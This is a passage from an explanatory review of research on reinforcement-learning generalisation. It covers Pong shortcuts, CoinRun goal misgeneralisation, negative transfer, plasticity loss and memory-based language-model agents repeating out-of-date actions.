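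LEEP combines the policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. At a familiar junction, where every policy turns left, the combined policy also turns left. If one policy gives left a probability of 0.9 and another gives right 0.9, the combined policy chooses each half the time, so it does not get stuck repeating a wrong turn. During training, LEEP also penalises each policy for differing from the combined one, because four policies with nothing in common would not combine into a sensible policy.

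Ghosh and colleagues compared LEEP with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that makes an action more likely when it brings more reward than expected. They used four games from Procgen, a collection of simple video games in which a program can always generate new levels. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels from the full range. On new levels, LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish.

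When PPO trained on only 50 Maze levels, its score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from. LEEP's score did not decline like this. Four separate policies trained without LEEP's penalty for disagreement did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so having several policies explains only part of LEEP's gain.

These results support the theory, but the approximation is crude because four policies represent only a small sample of the environments the agent could be in. LEEP also has no memory, so while it can avoid endlessly repeating a failed action, it cannot exclude that action from later attempts.

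### A shortcut in Pong

An agent can also draw the wrong lesson from plenty of relevant experience, as a robot would if it associated the open bridge with the café tables. In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer's paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent can therefore win by watching its opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

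In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) tested for this shortcut by altering the game's working memory while it ran. In their "lazy enemy" version, the opponent stands still after hitting the ball until the agent returns it. The ball behaves as before, but the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the ball is going. PPO agents trained on the normal game scored 16.0 in that game and −12.6 against the lazy enemy, on a scale from −21 to 21. PPO agents trained against the lazy enemy scored 18.1 against it, so the altered game is no harder to learn.

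Importance maps, a common way to inspect a network, would not have revealed the problem. They highlight the parts of a picture that influence the network's choice. For these agents, they highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent follows the ball. But the maps do not show how the network uses these objects.

People's scores barely changed, from −13.7 in the normal game to −12.2 in the altered one. The agents' score, after it collapsed, was about as good as the human players' score. The experiment shows that people's skill did not depend on the opponent's movements, but it does not show that people are better at Pong.

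### Simplified games and human players

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended this test to 17 games and about 30 variations. Most of the variations make a game easier or change only its appearance. Added difficulty cannot explain why an agent fails at a game that has become easier. The table shows typical scores before and after the change for DQN, PPO and IMPALA, a method that collects experience from many copies of the game at once.

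| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: the opponent stands still after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars on the road to be crossed stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing: the player's figure turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
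| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

To check that the changes were simplifications, Blüml and colleagues ran an online study with 128 people (134 according to their results section) on 15 of the games. Each participant practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a changed version for 15. Human scores rose sharply in 11 games and noticeably in two more. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze.

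Blüml and colleagues measured the agents' losses relative to random play, so a loss of 100% means an agent does no better than chance. IMPALA lost more than half its score in ten of the same 15 games, and the other agents that learned from raw pixels lost even more. Average scores over the full set of variations fell for every type of agent.

Object-centric agents were a partial exception. They first extract information about objects from the picture, such as their positions and sizes, and use it to choose their actions, so a change of colour hardly affects them. The performance of the most robust kind, SCoBots, which uses decision trees, fell by about 20% overall and by less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. Most changes to the rules of play still caused large losses for object-centric agents, so a better description of the scene removes some shortcuts but not all.

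The other exception is IMPALA, whose average score stayed above that of expert human players even in the changed games. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its smoother updates and its way of collecting experience may be responsible, but they did not test this. Despite its high average, IMPALA failed completely in some games, such as Kangaroo.

The contrast with people is striking, but Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 changes because they hurt most agents and because they expected people to cope with them. The results therefore show that such failures exist in many games, but not how often an arbitrary change would cause one. People also bring a lifetime of experience with moving objects to a new game, while the agents had seen only the game itself.

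A large drop in score does not always prove that the agent learned a shortcut, either. In the 2024 study by Delfosse and colleagues, PPO agents trained directly on Kangaroo without the dangers also scored 0. An agent earns points in the normal game by punching monkeys, and without them it may never find a reward that would teach it to climb to the top. In Freeway, the agents had never seen a road full of stationary cars, so they may have failed because the situation was new to them rather than because they relied on a false cue. Pong is the clearest case of a shortcut, because the change removes one specific cue and agents can easily learn to play without it.

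### CoinRun: the skill carries over, the aim does not

An earlier experiment with a Procgen game made this kind of failure widely known. In CoinRun, the agent runs from left to right past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it elsewhere. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong aim. This can be worse than losing the skills, because a capable agent can do more damage.

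The success rate alone can conceal the problem, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, while a program that kept moving right and jumped at random collected it in 56%.

During training, the agent never had a reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in a new level.

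However, the informative levels must not be too rare. If the coin is away from the end of the level in only one level out of 1,000, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.1% of its reward, so training gives it little incentive to change. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a general version of this for agents that nearly maximise average reward. Designers can add more such levels only for ambiguities they have noticed. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore studies whether one can predict an agent's behaviour from its training, and compares over 100 training procedures in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

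### When training in a different environment is better

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent is sometimes better off training in a different environment from the one in which it will later act. The paper compares this to tennis, where a player preparing for a windy outdoor match might learn the basic strokes faster in a calm indoor hall.

They built small versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, listed every possible state and calculated the probability of every transition. They then added a small random number to each probability, so that a ghost, for example, occasionally jumps to a place it could not normally reach. The random numbers changed before every game. They trained one group of agents in the noisy game and another in the noise-free game, then tested both in the noisy one. The agents used simple methods that keep a table of values,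 and each trained for 1,000 games.

Across 60 versions of the three games, Bono and colleagues found several cases in which agents trained in the noise-free game scored higher. The gap lasted until the end of training and appeared with two learning methods and two ways of exploring. Results were similar for a more meaningful change, in which Pac-Man's ghosts sometimes teleported. Agents trained with ordinary ghosts did better against the teleporting ghosts than agents trained with them.

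To find out when this happens, Bono and colleagues compared which actions each group had tried in which states. When both groups had tried nearly the same combinations, the agents from the calmer environment did as well as the others or better. When each group had tried many combinations that the other had not, the agents trained in the test environment tended to do better, just as a tennis player who has never faced a smash indoors will not be ready for one outdoors. The relationship is loose, with a correlation between the difference in exploration and the difference in score of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong.

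Noise probably causes the effect by making results harder to interpret. Suppose a robot chooses between two delivery routes, and one earns 1 more reward per trip on average, but random delays give the reward for each trip a standard deviation of 5. The robot needs about 200 trips on each route before the difference reaches two standard errors. Without delays, the same route is better, and one trip on each is enough to show it. The advantage of training without noise should shrink with unlimited training, because a robot in the noisy environment would eventually learn the difference too.

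This result is compatible with the collapse in Pong. In Bono and colleagues' basic version of Pong, the opponent moves at random, so an agent cannot learn to use its paddle as a clue to the ball's position. A simpler training environment helps if the agent can still learn the actions it will need, but harms if its simplicity makes a false cue reliable during training. The evidence comes from small games and mostly from agents that store values in tables, and Bono and colleagues leave open how far it extends to neural networks and real robots.

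### How far this applies to large pretrained models

The agents in Pong and CoinRun learned only from the one game they played. A large pretrained model was also trained on text about coins, keys and ball games, so it depends less on coincidences in one set of levels. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on seven difficult Atari games without any training on them. The prompt listed only the available actions. In Freeway, Gravitar and Solaris, the model matched or beat agents that had trained for hundreds of thousands of steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, it identified that it had to fetch a key but consistently failed to reach it. Unlike the CoinRun agent, it had the right goal but lacked the skill to achieve it.

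Newer models still have some of this weakness. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo et al., 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 Atari games, pausing the game while each model generated its response. It also tested PPO agents, each trained on a single game, on 16 of the games, and they came first in 14. The models' most frequent errors were about motion, such as which way a ball was moving. Because the benchmark used the standard versions of the games, the ranking shows the value of specialised practice when the test matches the training, but not how the models would perform against a lazy opponent or on a road full of stationary cars.

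Pretrained models can still repeat a useless action even when they can see their past actions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played Breakout with the whole history of the game in its prompt and its reasoning switched off, it chose to do nothing in 49% of its turns late in the game. When the prompt instead contained a short selection of recent and important events, the figure was under 1%. Models also relied on old text that no longer matched the screen. A model acting as judge attributed 22% of the observable failures of two weaker models to this reliance on old text, but only 5% of those of two stronger models, so the problem seems to shrink as models improve.

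Developers often train a pretrained model further by reinforcement learning on a limited set of tasks, which can bring the older problems back. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies much the same argument as Ghosh and colleagues to language models that reason step by step. A model trained on a fixed set of questions can earn the full reward by memorising the answers, so the usual objective gives it no incentive to reconsider a failed attempt, although such reflection may still appear during training. The paper proposes an objective under which the model remains uncertain about which task it faces, so that a failed attempt provides useful information.

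Further training on one task often helps on others. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained language-model agents in one environment and tested them in different ones, some of which required different knowledge and actions. Most agents improved, so they had not simply overfit as the Maze agents with 50 levels did. For example, training agents to answer questions by searching raised scores in a simulated online shop by about 8 points for a small model and 18 for a larger one. However, the gains were much smaller than in the training environment, and some agents got worse in some environments.

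The choice of training tasks affects how well an agent's skills carry over to new situations. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study from Meta, found that agents did better in unfamiliar domains if their training environments gave them more information to process and required more planning. Letting the model reason step by step during training did much to preserve its performance in other domains, though it did not always improve its scores on the training tasks. Training the model on prepared examples before reinforcement learning helped keep it from forgetting what it already knew, but reduced its performance in domains the examples left out. The study also recommends slightly randomising the states the agent meets in training, which serves much the same purpose as moving the coin in a few levels of CoinRun.

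## When earlier learning makes new learning slower or worse

An agent that fails in a new situation can often train further there. Engineers usually start this training from the network the agent already has, because it may contain useful skills. But sometimes the old network learns the new task more slowly than a fresh one would, or never becomes as good. Researchers call this negative transfer. For any new task,

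transfer = performance after earlier training − performance when trained from scratch

and transfer is negative when this difference is below zero. For a fair comparison, both agents must get the same amount of training on the new task.

### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Suppose the delivery robot's owner moves it to a second city, along with a new robot whose network starts with random weights. The table shows the share of deliveries each robot makes on time.

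| Trips in the second city | Experienced robot | New robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | 60% | 40% |
| 200 | 70% | 65% |
| 300 | 75% | 80% |
| 400 | 78% | 88% |
| 500 | 80% | 90% |

The experienced robot's past helps it at the start, when it leads by 30 points, but hurts its final level, which is 10 points below the new robot's. The time needed to reach a threshold can favour either robot, depending on the threshold. The experienced robot reaches 60% first, but it takes 500 trips to reach 80%, while the new robot takes only 300.

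The average over the whole learning curve also depends on how many trips are counted. Over these 500 trips, the experienced robot averages about 4 points more. If both robots then stay at their final levels for another 500 trips, it averages 3 points less. An owner who needs deliveries for a week is therefore better off keeping the old network, while one who plans to stay for years is better off starting with a new one.

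Real learning curves can cross in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compared two critics, networks that estimate values, on robot tasks with unfamiliar scenes or objects. One was pretrained on 64 other tasks, and the other started from scratch. The pretrained critic began with a much higher success rate but lost its lead within one round of training and then fell behind.

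### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Negative transfer is easy to confuse with forgetting and loss of plasticity. Forgetting is the loss of an old skill, as when the robot learns the second city and can no longer find its way around the first. Loss of plasticity means that a network becomes less able to learn from new data. For example, a robot may learn its fifty-first city badly, even though it would have learned the same city well as its second.

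Loss of plasticity can cause negative transfer, but so can a single unsuitable earlier task. Researchers can distinguish these causes by varying the agent's earlier training. If the result depends mainly on which task came first, the two tasks are a bad match. If it depends mainly on how long the network has been training, the network has probably lost plasticity.

### What goes wrong inside the network

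A network's early layers turn the raw input into features, and its later layers use the features to choose an action. Training on one task strengthens the features that help with that task and can discard others. If the network first trained in a city with drawbridges but no traffic lights, it may respond strongly to raised bridges and hardly at all to traffic lights. In a city full of traffic lights, it has to rebuild its features before its choices can improve.

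Early data can also have too much influence. Many agents keep their experience in a replay buffer and train on samples from it, so they use the oldest entries most often. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) use "primacy bias" to mean an agent's tendency to overfit its first experiences. They updated a simulated four-legged robot's network 100,000 times on its first 100 steps, and the network did not recover even after almost a million more steps of normal training. In another test, a fresh network learned quickly from the data a failing agent had collected, so the data were adequate and the problem was in the failing agent's network.

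Some units of a network stop responding. A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If training makes the sum negative for every input, the unit always outputs 0. Small changes to its incoming weights then don't affect the network's error, so gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to its effect on the error, leaves them unchanged. Researchers call units with little or no activity dormant.

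A neural network's weights tend to grow during long training, which makes them harder to change. An update of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%.

Finally, the agent may explore too little. Reinforcement learning makes successful actions more likely, so the agent tries the alternatives less often. A robot that takes the bridge with 99.9% probability tries the long road about once in 1,000 trips, so after the bridge closes, it may fail many times before it tries the road.

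Researchers measure this confidence with entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each action. An even choice between two routes has an entropy of 0.69, while a 99.9% preference for one has 0.008. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language-model search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, by which point it had stopped exploring. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a model whose entropy is close to zero is hard to train further.

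A good policy should become more confident during training, which lowers its entropy, so the training method in *Long-MDR* (2026) treats a lasting fall in entropy as a collapse only if the reward has also stopped improving. When it detects a collapse, it restores an earlier copy of the model from before the collapse and resumes training with a larger bonus for randomness.

*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much this confidence can matter. After a simulated robot arm learned to reach targets, the researchers locked its first joint, so it had to find new movements. The arm adapted much better when they reset the randomness of its actions to the starting level and left the rest of the network unchanged. A stronger reward for randomness also helped.

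### When the order of tasks matters

Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* that negative transfer is common when agents learn tasks one after another. An earlier version, *Reset & Distill* (2024), used simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection. The published version adds Atari games and other simulated robots.

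In the opening experiment, the arm was trained to sweep an object into a target, then push an object past a wall, then close a window, with 3 million training steps per task. The experiment used PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that rewards a policy for staying somewhat random. Both methods can learn the pushing and window tasks from scratch. After the sweeping task, both failed completely at pushing, but then did much better at closing the window.

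Ahn and colleagues argue that a general loss of plasticity cannot explain this recovery. The recovery alone does not prove their point, because closing a window may be easier. Many units inside the network were dormant, but other common indicators suggested that the network could still learn. Four methods for preserving plasticity also did not solve the problem.

They then ran 780 experiments with pairs of tasks, covering 39 pairings of task groups with ten repetitions for each learning method. Earlier learning generally harmed PPO more than SAC. With SAC, pushing tasks did little harm to the tasks that followed them, but were hard to learn after other tasks. Sweeping tasks caused negative transfer when learned first and were subject to it when learned second, while tasks that involved moving a plate showed little in either position. Whether two tasks are a good match can therefore depend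 on which one is learned first.

For longer sequences, Ahn and colleagues compared ordinary further training (fine-tuning) with two other methods. ClonEx trains the agent to keep imitating its earlier policies on old tasks. Reset & Distill, their own method, works as follows:

1. A network with random weights learns the new task by trial and error.
2. A second network learns to reproduce the action probabilities of the first. This copying is called distillation.
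3. While copying, the second network also practises on stored samples from earlier tasks, so that it does not forget them.
4. The program stores a small sample from the new task and resets the first network before the next task.

If π is the second network's policy, its training minimises

Σ KL(π_new ‖ π) + Σ KL(π ‖ π_old)

where π_new is the policy for the new task, and π_old stands for the stored policies from earlier tasks. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two policies give every action the same probability, and grows as they differ.

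The table shows results for SAC on two sequences that Ahn and colleagues chose, one for very low negative transfer and one for very high. A transfer of −0.5 means the success rate on a newly learned task was on average 50 percentage points lower than after training from scratch.

| Method | Transfer, easy sequence | Transfer, hard sequence | Forgetting, easy sequence | Forgetting, hard sequence |
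|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.096 | −0.500 | 0.900 | 0.504 |
| ClonEx | −0.057 | −0.513 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Reset & Distill | −0.002 | −0.041 | 0.000 | 0.008 |

ClonEx almost eliminated forgetting, but its transfer in the hard sequence was as bad as fine-tuning's, so remembering old tasks and learning new ones are separate problems. In a sequence of randomly chosen tasks, which better represents a typical case, fine-tuning had a transfer of −0.193 with SAC and −0.425 with PPO.

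Reset & Distill learns every new task from scratch, so its transfer is near zero. This avoids harm from earlier tasks but also gives up any help from them. The choice of tasks favours this approach, because Ahn and colleagues selected only tasks that an agent can learn from scratch within 3 million steps. On a harder task, an agent might succeed only by using earlier experience.

Old features can harm even a network that starts with random weights. When Ahn and colleagues reset the learning network but let it use features from a network that stored the earlier skills, it again struggled with the pushing task. It succeeded only when they also removed this connection.

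### Thousands of tasks in a row

Psychologists described loss of plasticity in neural networks around the turn of the century. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested for it systematically in modern networks. In one experiment, they trained a network on a sequence of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder over time. The network got up to 88% of test pictures right in early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did little better than a simple linear model, or worse, depending on its settings.

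In another experiment, earlier learning first helped a network and later hindered it. Dohare and colleagues trained the network to recognise five classes of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100, letting it keep access to all the earlier pictures. At each stage, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The network with earlier training was more accurate at first, but it began to fall behind after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

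They also trained a simulated ant-like robot with PPO and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The robot walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance collapsed after about 3 million steps, and after 20 million it failed in every episode. An agent's data change as its behaviour changes, so it can lose plasticity even in a stationary environment.

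Dohare and colleagues proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation, which resets a few little-used units at a time. The method rates each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent inputs. It gives the lowest-rated unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit does not disturb what the network already does. It then protects the unit from another reset for a while. In a layer of 512 units, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

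In the experiment with 100 classes, continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity. In the walking task, it worked well when combined with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Dohare and colleagues conclude that a network needs a continual supply of randomness to keep learning, but their evidence is mixed. In the task with pairs of pictures, L2 regularisation alone kept improving the network's learning over at least 5,000 tasks. But in the walking task with constant friction, it made the weights so small that the robot could not commit to a good way of walking.

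### Large pretrained models

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) looked for the same decline in language models with 5 to 314 million parameters. The researchers trained each model on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) at a time. After each full rotation, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, a ninth language, and measured its error over the whole learning curve.

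For most of the larger models, the rotation at first made Vietnamese easier to learn and later made it harder. The decline began after the first rotation in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages.

From these results, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimated when the decline begins:

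T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

P is the number of parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens, and T is the number of training blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling a model's size lets it train on about 1.8 times as many tokens before the decline. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model is more than 20 times the size of any model trained in the study.

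The effects were small, in many cases a few per cent or less. The experiment also compared the model with itself at an earlier stage, not with an untrained model. A model that has lost some plasticity may therefore still learn Vietnamese faster than an untrained one would. The experiment shows declining plasticity, but it does not show negative transfer in the sense of doing worse than a model trained from scratch.

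Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues could not find a single internal cause of the decline in learning. In the 106-million-parameter model, the weights shrank for part of the time that learning was getting worse. In the 12-million-parameter model, learning kept deteriorating after the fifth rotation although the share of dormant units did not rise. Growing weights and dormant units are useful warning signs, but neither reliably measures plasticity.

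An earlier result fits the formula's prediction for a billion parameters. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two stages of OLMo-1B, a model of about that size. Before further training to follow instructions, the model was better after 3 trillion tokens than after 2.3 trillion. After that training, the 3-trillion-token version scored over 2% worse on several standard tests. The paper found no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

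The proposed explanation for the decline is that the weights become more sensitive to change as training continues. In small models, adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage the longer the model had trained. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it destroys more of what a heavily trained model has learned. This is partly forgetting, but the OLMo model also did up to 3% worse at following instructions, the skill that fine-tuning was supposed to teach.

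Large models can also learn tasks one after another with little difficulty. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. On one set of tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model's average success rate rose from about 57% to 81%, with almost no forgetting. A model trained on all the tasks together reached 86%, and extra training on the weakest task closed the gap. Elastic weight consolidation, a method that protects weights important for old tasks, reached only 66% because the protection made new tasks harder to learn.

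The good result depended on combining a large pretrained model, reinforcement learning from the model's own attempts, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a compact correction to them. Average success fell to 30% when the model imitated examples instead of using reinforcement learning, to 13% with a network of 12 million parameters, and to 7% without LoRA. The longest sequence had 30 tasks, far fewer than the 2,000 in the picture experiment, so the study does not show that such models can keep learning indefinitely.

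Shorter sequences of language tasks also seem to do limited harm. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned language models on three tasks in a row and found that later tasks became only slightly harder to learn.

Too much training on examples can limit what a language model gains from later reinforcement learning. *EvoLM* (2025) trained a billion-parameter model on the same 100,000 examples between 1 and 32 times, and found that reinforcement learning added little after many repetitions. This may be partly because a model that already does well has less room to improve. But *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found cases in which the model with the higher score before reinforcement learning finished with the lower score. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), cites evidence that a version saved earlier in fine-tuning can be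 a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) tests for this problem by training a model on one task and then another, and comparing it with the original model trained only on the second. The paper finds that its own training method, which keeps the weights closer to the original model's, preserves more plasticity than standard reinforcement learning.

### What the remedies cost

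An agent can discard what it learned from its experience while keeping the experience itself. Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some or all of a network's layers but kept the replay buffer of past experience. Across a set of simulated movement tasks, this raised SAC's typical score from 501 to 656. Performance dropped after each reset, though in one task it recovered within a few thousand steps. Emptying the buffer as well greatly harmed performance.

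Even a short drop in performance can be dangerous outside a simulation, since a delivery robot might drive into traffic during those steps. Keeping the buffer also helps only while its records are correct. If a bridge has closed permanently, a fresh network trained on trips from before the closure would learn to take the bridge again.

Smaller resets can reduce the disruption but don't always remove it. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) found that two methods for resetting individual units made training unstable in the walking task with changing friction, and their performance eventually declined. The paper's method resets units only partially, and it consistently reached its best performance after each change of friction.

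Regularisation avoids sudden drops, but it limits useful learning as well as harmful changes. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) for the finding that stronger pressure towards small weights makes a language model easier to adapt but raises its pretraining error. Springer and colleagues found a similar trade-off in fine-tuning, where limiting changes to the weights protects old abilities but can leave the model less able to learn the new task.

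The main objection to resetting is that much of the discarded knowledge may still be useful. In the experiment with 100 classes, earlier learning helped the network until it had learned about 40 classes, and resetting at every stage would have lost that advantage. *ACCRUE* (2026), which trained a large robot model on a series of tasks, found that resetting the critic before each stage slowed learning and modestly increased forgetting.

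No fixed rule about resetting will suit every task. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured transfer between many pairs of tasks and found that some tasks were harder to learn after training on nearly any other task. In another sequence of tasks, most transfer was positive. An agent could therefore decide for each new task whether to reset. The method in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) briefly tries a fresh network, the latest network and one that combines knowledge from earlier tasks, then continues from whichever does best.

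But a brief trial mostly measures the head start. In the example of the second city, the experienced robot is still ahead after 200 trips, so we would choose it based on a trial of that length, even though the new robot eventually does 10 points better.

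## Why agents with memory repeat actions that no longer work

Most language-model agents learn on the job by keeping records of earlier tasks as text, notes or scripts and rereading them when a new task arrives, rather than by changing their weights. A mistake in such a record should be easy to correct, but someone has to notice it first. In several recent experiments, agents repeated an action that had stopped working even though the correct information was in their prompt or they could have found it with one search.

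### How an agent stores and retrieves earlier tasks

A common kind of agent memory holds pairs, each consisting of a past request and what the agent did about it. It works as follows:

1. When a new request arrives, a program converts it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. The program compares this vector with those of the stored requests and retrieves the most similar pairs, often between one and four.
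3. The program adds these pairs to the model's prompt as worked examples, and the model generates its actions.
4. After the task, the agent or a separate filter decides whether to store the new pair.

Unlike case-based reasoning, this cycle has no step for revising the old solution, so nothing makes the agent ask whether that solution still works.

Agents can also keep experience in simpler forms. The earlier task may remain in the conversation, or the agent may write a memory file that it sees at the start of every session. It may also save a script, often called a skill, and run it again for similar requests.

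### Similar requests bring similar actions

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents with this kind of memory. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The more closely a new request resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the output stored with it. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following and found it with larger models too.

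Experience-following helps when the stored output is right and hurts when it is wrong. The table shows each agent's success rate under four rules for storing new tasks.

| What the agent adds to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a fixed set of correct examples) | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that an automatic evaluator approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
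| Tasks whose result passes a strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The hospital agent that stored everything accumulated over 2,400 records and did worse than the one that kept its original 100. When it stored a wrong answer, it used that answer as an example for the next similar question, got that question wrong too, and stored the new error. When Xiong and colleagues replaced a driving agent's stored paths with correct ones, performance rose immediately, so errors in memory were at least part of the cause. The strict check is hard to reproduce in practice because it compares each result with a known correct answer.

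Even a filter that admitted only correct records would not protect an agent from later changes in its environment, because those changes could make the stored records wrong.

One likely reason agents copy their earlier actions is that language models are good at picking up patterns from examples in their prompt. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, argue that agents treat their own earlier responses as such examples. When generating a response, the models they studied gave strong attention to their previous responses, meaning they drew heavily on that text. In identical situations, the models imitated themselves more after a long conversation than after a short one. The attention pattern and the imitation occur together, but this does not prove that the attention pattern causes the imitation.

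### Experience Rot

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested what happens when correct experience goes out of date. In one example, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees", as the calendar service requires. The service then renames the field "guests". The next request comes with a tool definition that lists "guests" among the fields the service accepts, but the agent still writes "attendees". The service ignores the unknown field, replies that it accepted the call, and stores a meeting without participants. The agent tells the user that the meeting is scheduled. An agent that had never done the earlier task used "guests" and succeeded.

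Xu and colleagues built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. Some changes rename a field or a value. Others reverse or shift the meaning of a number, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest. They compared three groups of agents on the same final tasks:

- agents with no experience;
- agents with valid experience, which had just completed a similar task on the same version;
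- agents with out-of-date experience, which had completed it on the other version.

The agents did the earlier tasks themselves, and an attempt counted only if its result was correct. Each change was tested in both directions, so the two experienced groups differed only in which version they had used before. All agents could search the current documentation. The table shows average results for six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3.

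| Where the agent can find the current rule | Success, no experience | Success, valid experience | Success, out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere: the documentation gives a number's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Documentation only (new field or value) | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Documentation and tool definition (new field or value) | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Documentation only (new meaning of a number) | 88% | 100% | 42% |

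The top row shows both the benefit and the harm of experience. With incomplete documentation, agents without experience mostly had to guess. They set the month correctly in every run where January was month 1, but in only 40% of runs where it was month 0. With valid experience, agents knew which numbering to use, and the average number of model calls fell from 5.1 to 3.1. With out-of-date experience, every agent began with the old numbering.

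If the service has changed with probability q, an agent with experience succeeds in (100 − 77q)% of tasks on average. Experience is therefore worth keeping when q is below about 48%, because the agent then does better than the 63% achieved without experience. But when the documentation lists the new field, agents without experience always succeed. Experience can then save effort, but it can't raise the success rate, and it lowers the rate if the service has changed.

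Such silent changes are realistic. Xu and colleagues point out that priority 1 is the highest priority in some interfaces to Todoist, a to-do application, and the lowest in others. They also cite tests in which four of five commercial services ignored an unknown field without reporting an error.

### How the agents missed the change

Experienced agents rarely searched the documentation before acting. When only the documentation listed the fields, every agent without experience searched it before its first change to the service, but only 1% of those with out-of-date experience did. Across the tests with complete documentation, at most 6% of experienced agents searched first, whether or not their experience was valid.

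Their reasoning did not distinguish the two cases either. In both experienced groups, about a quarter of the runs with visible reasoning referred to the earlier task. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the field it had used before was missing from the current tool definition, but used it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

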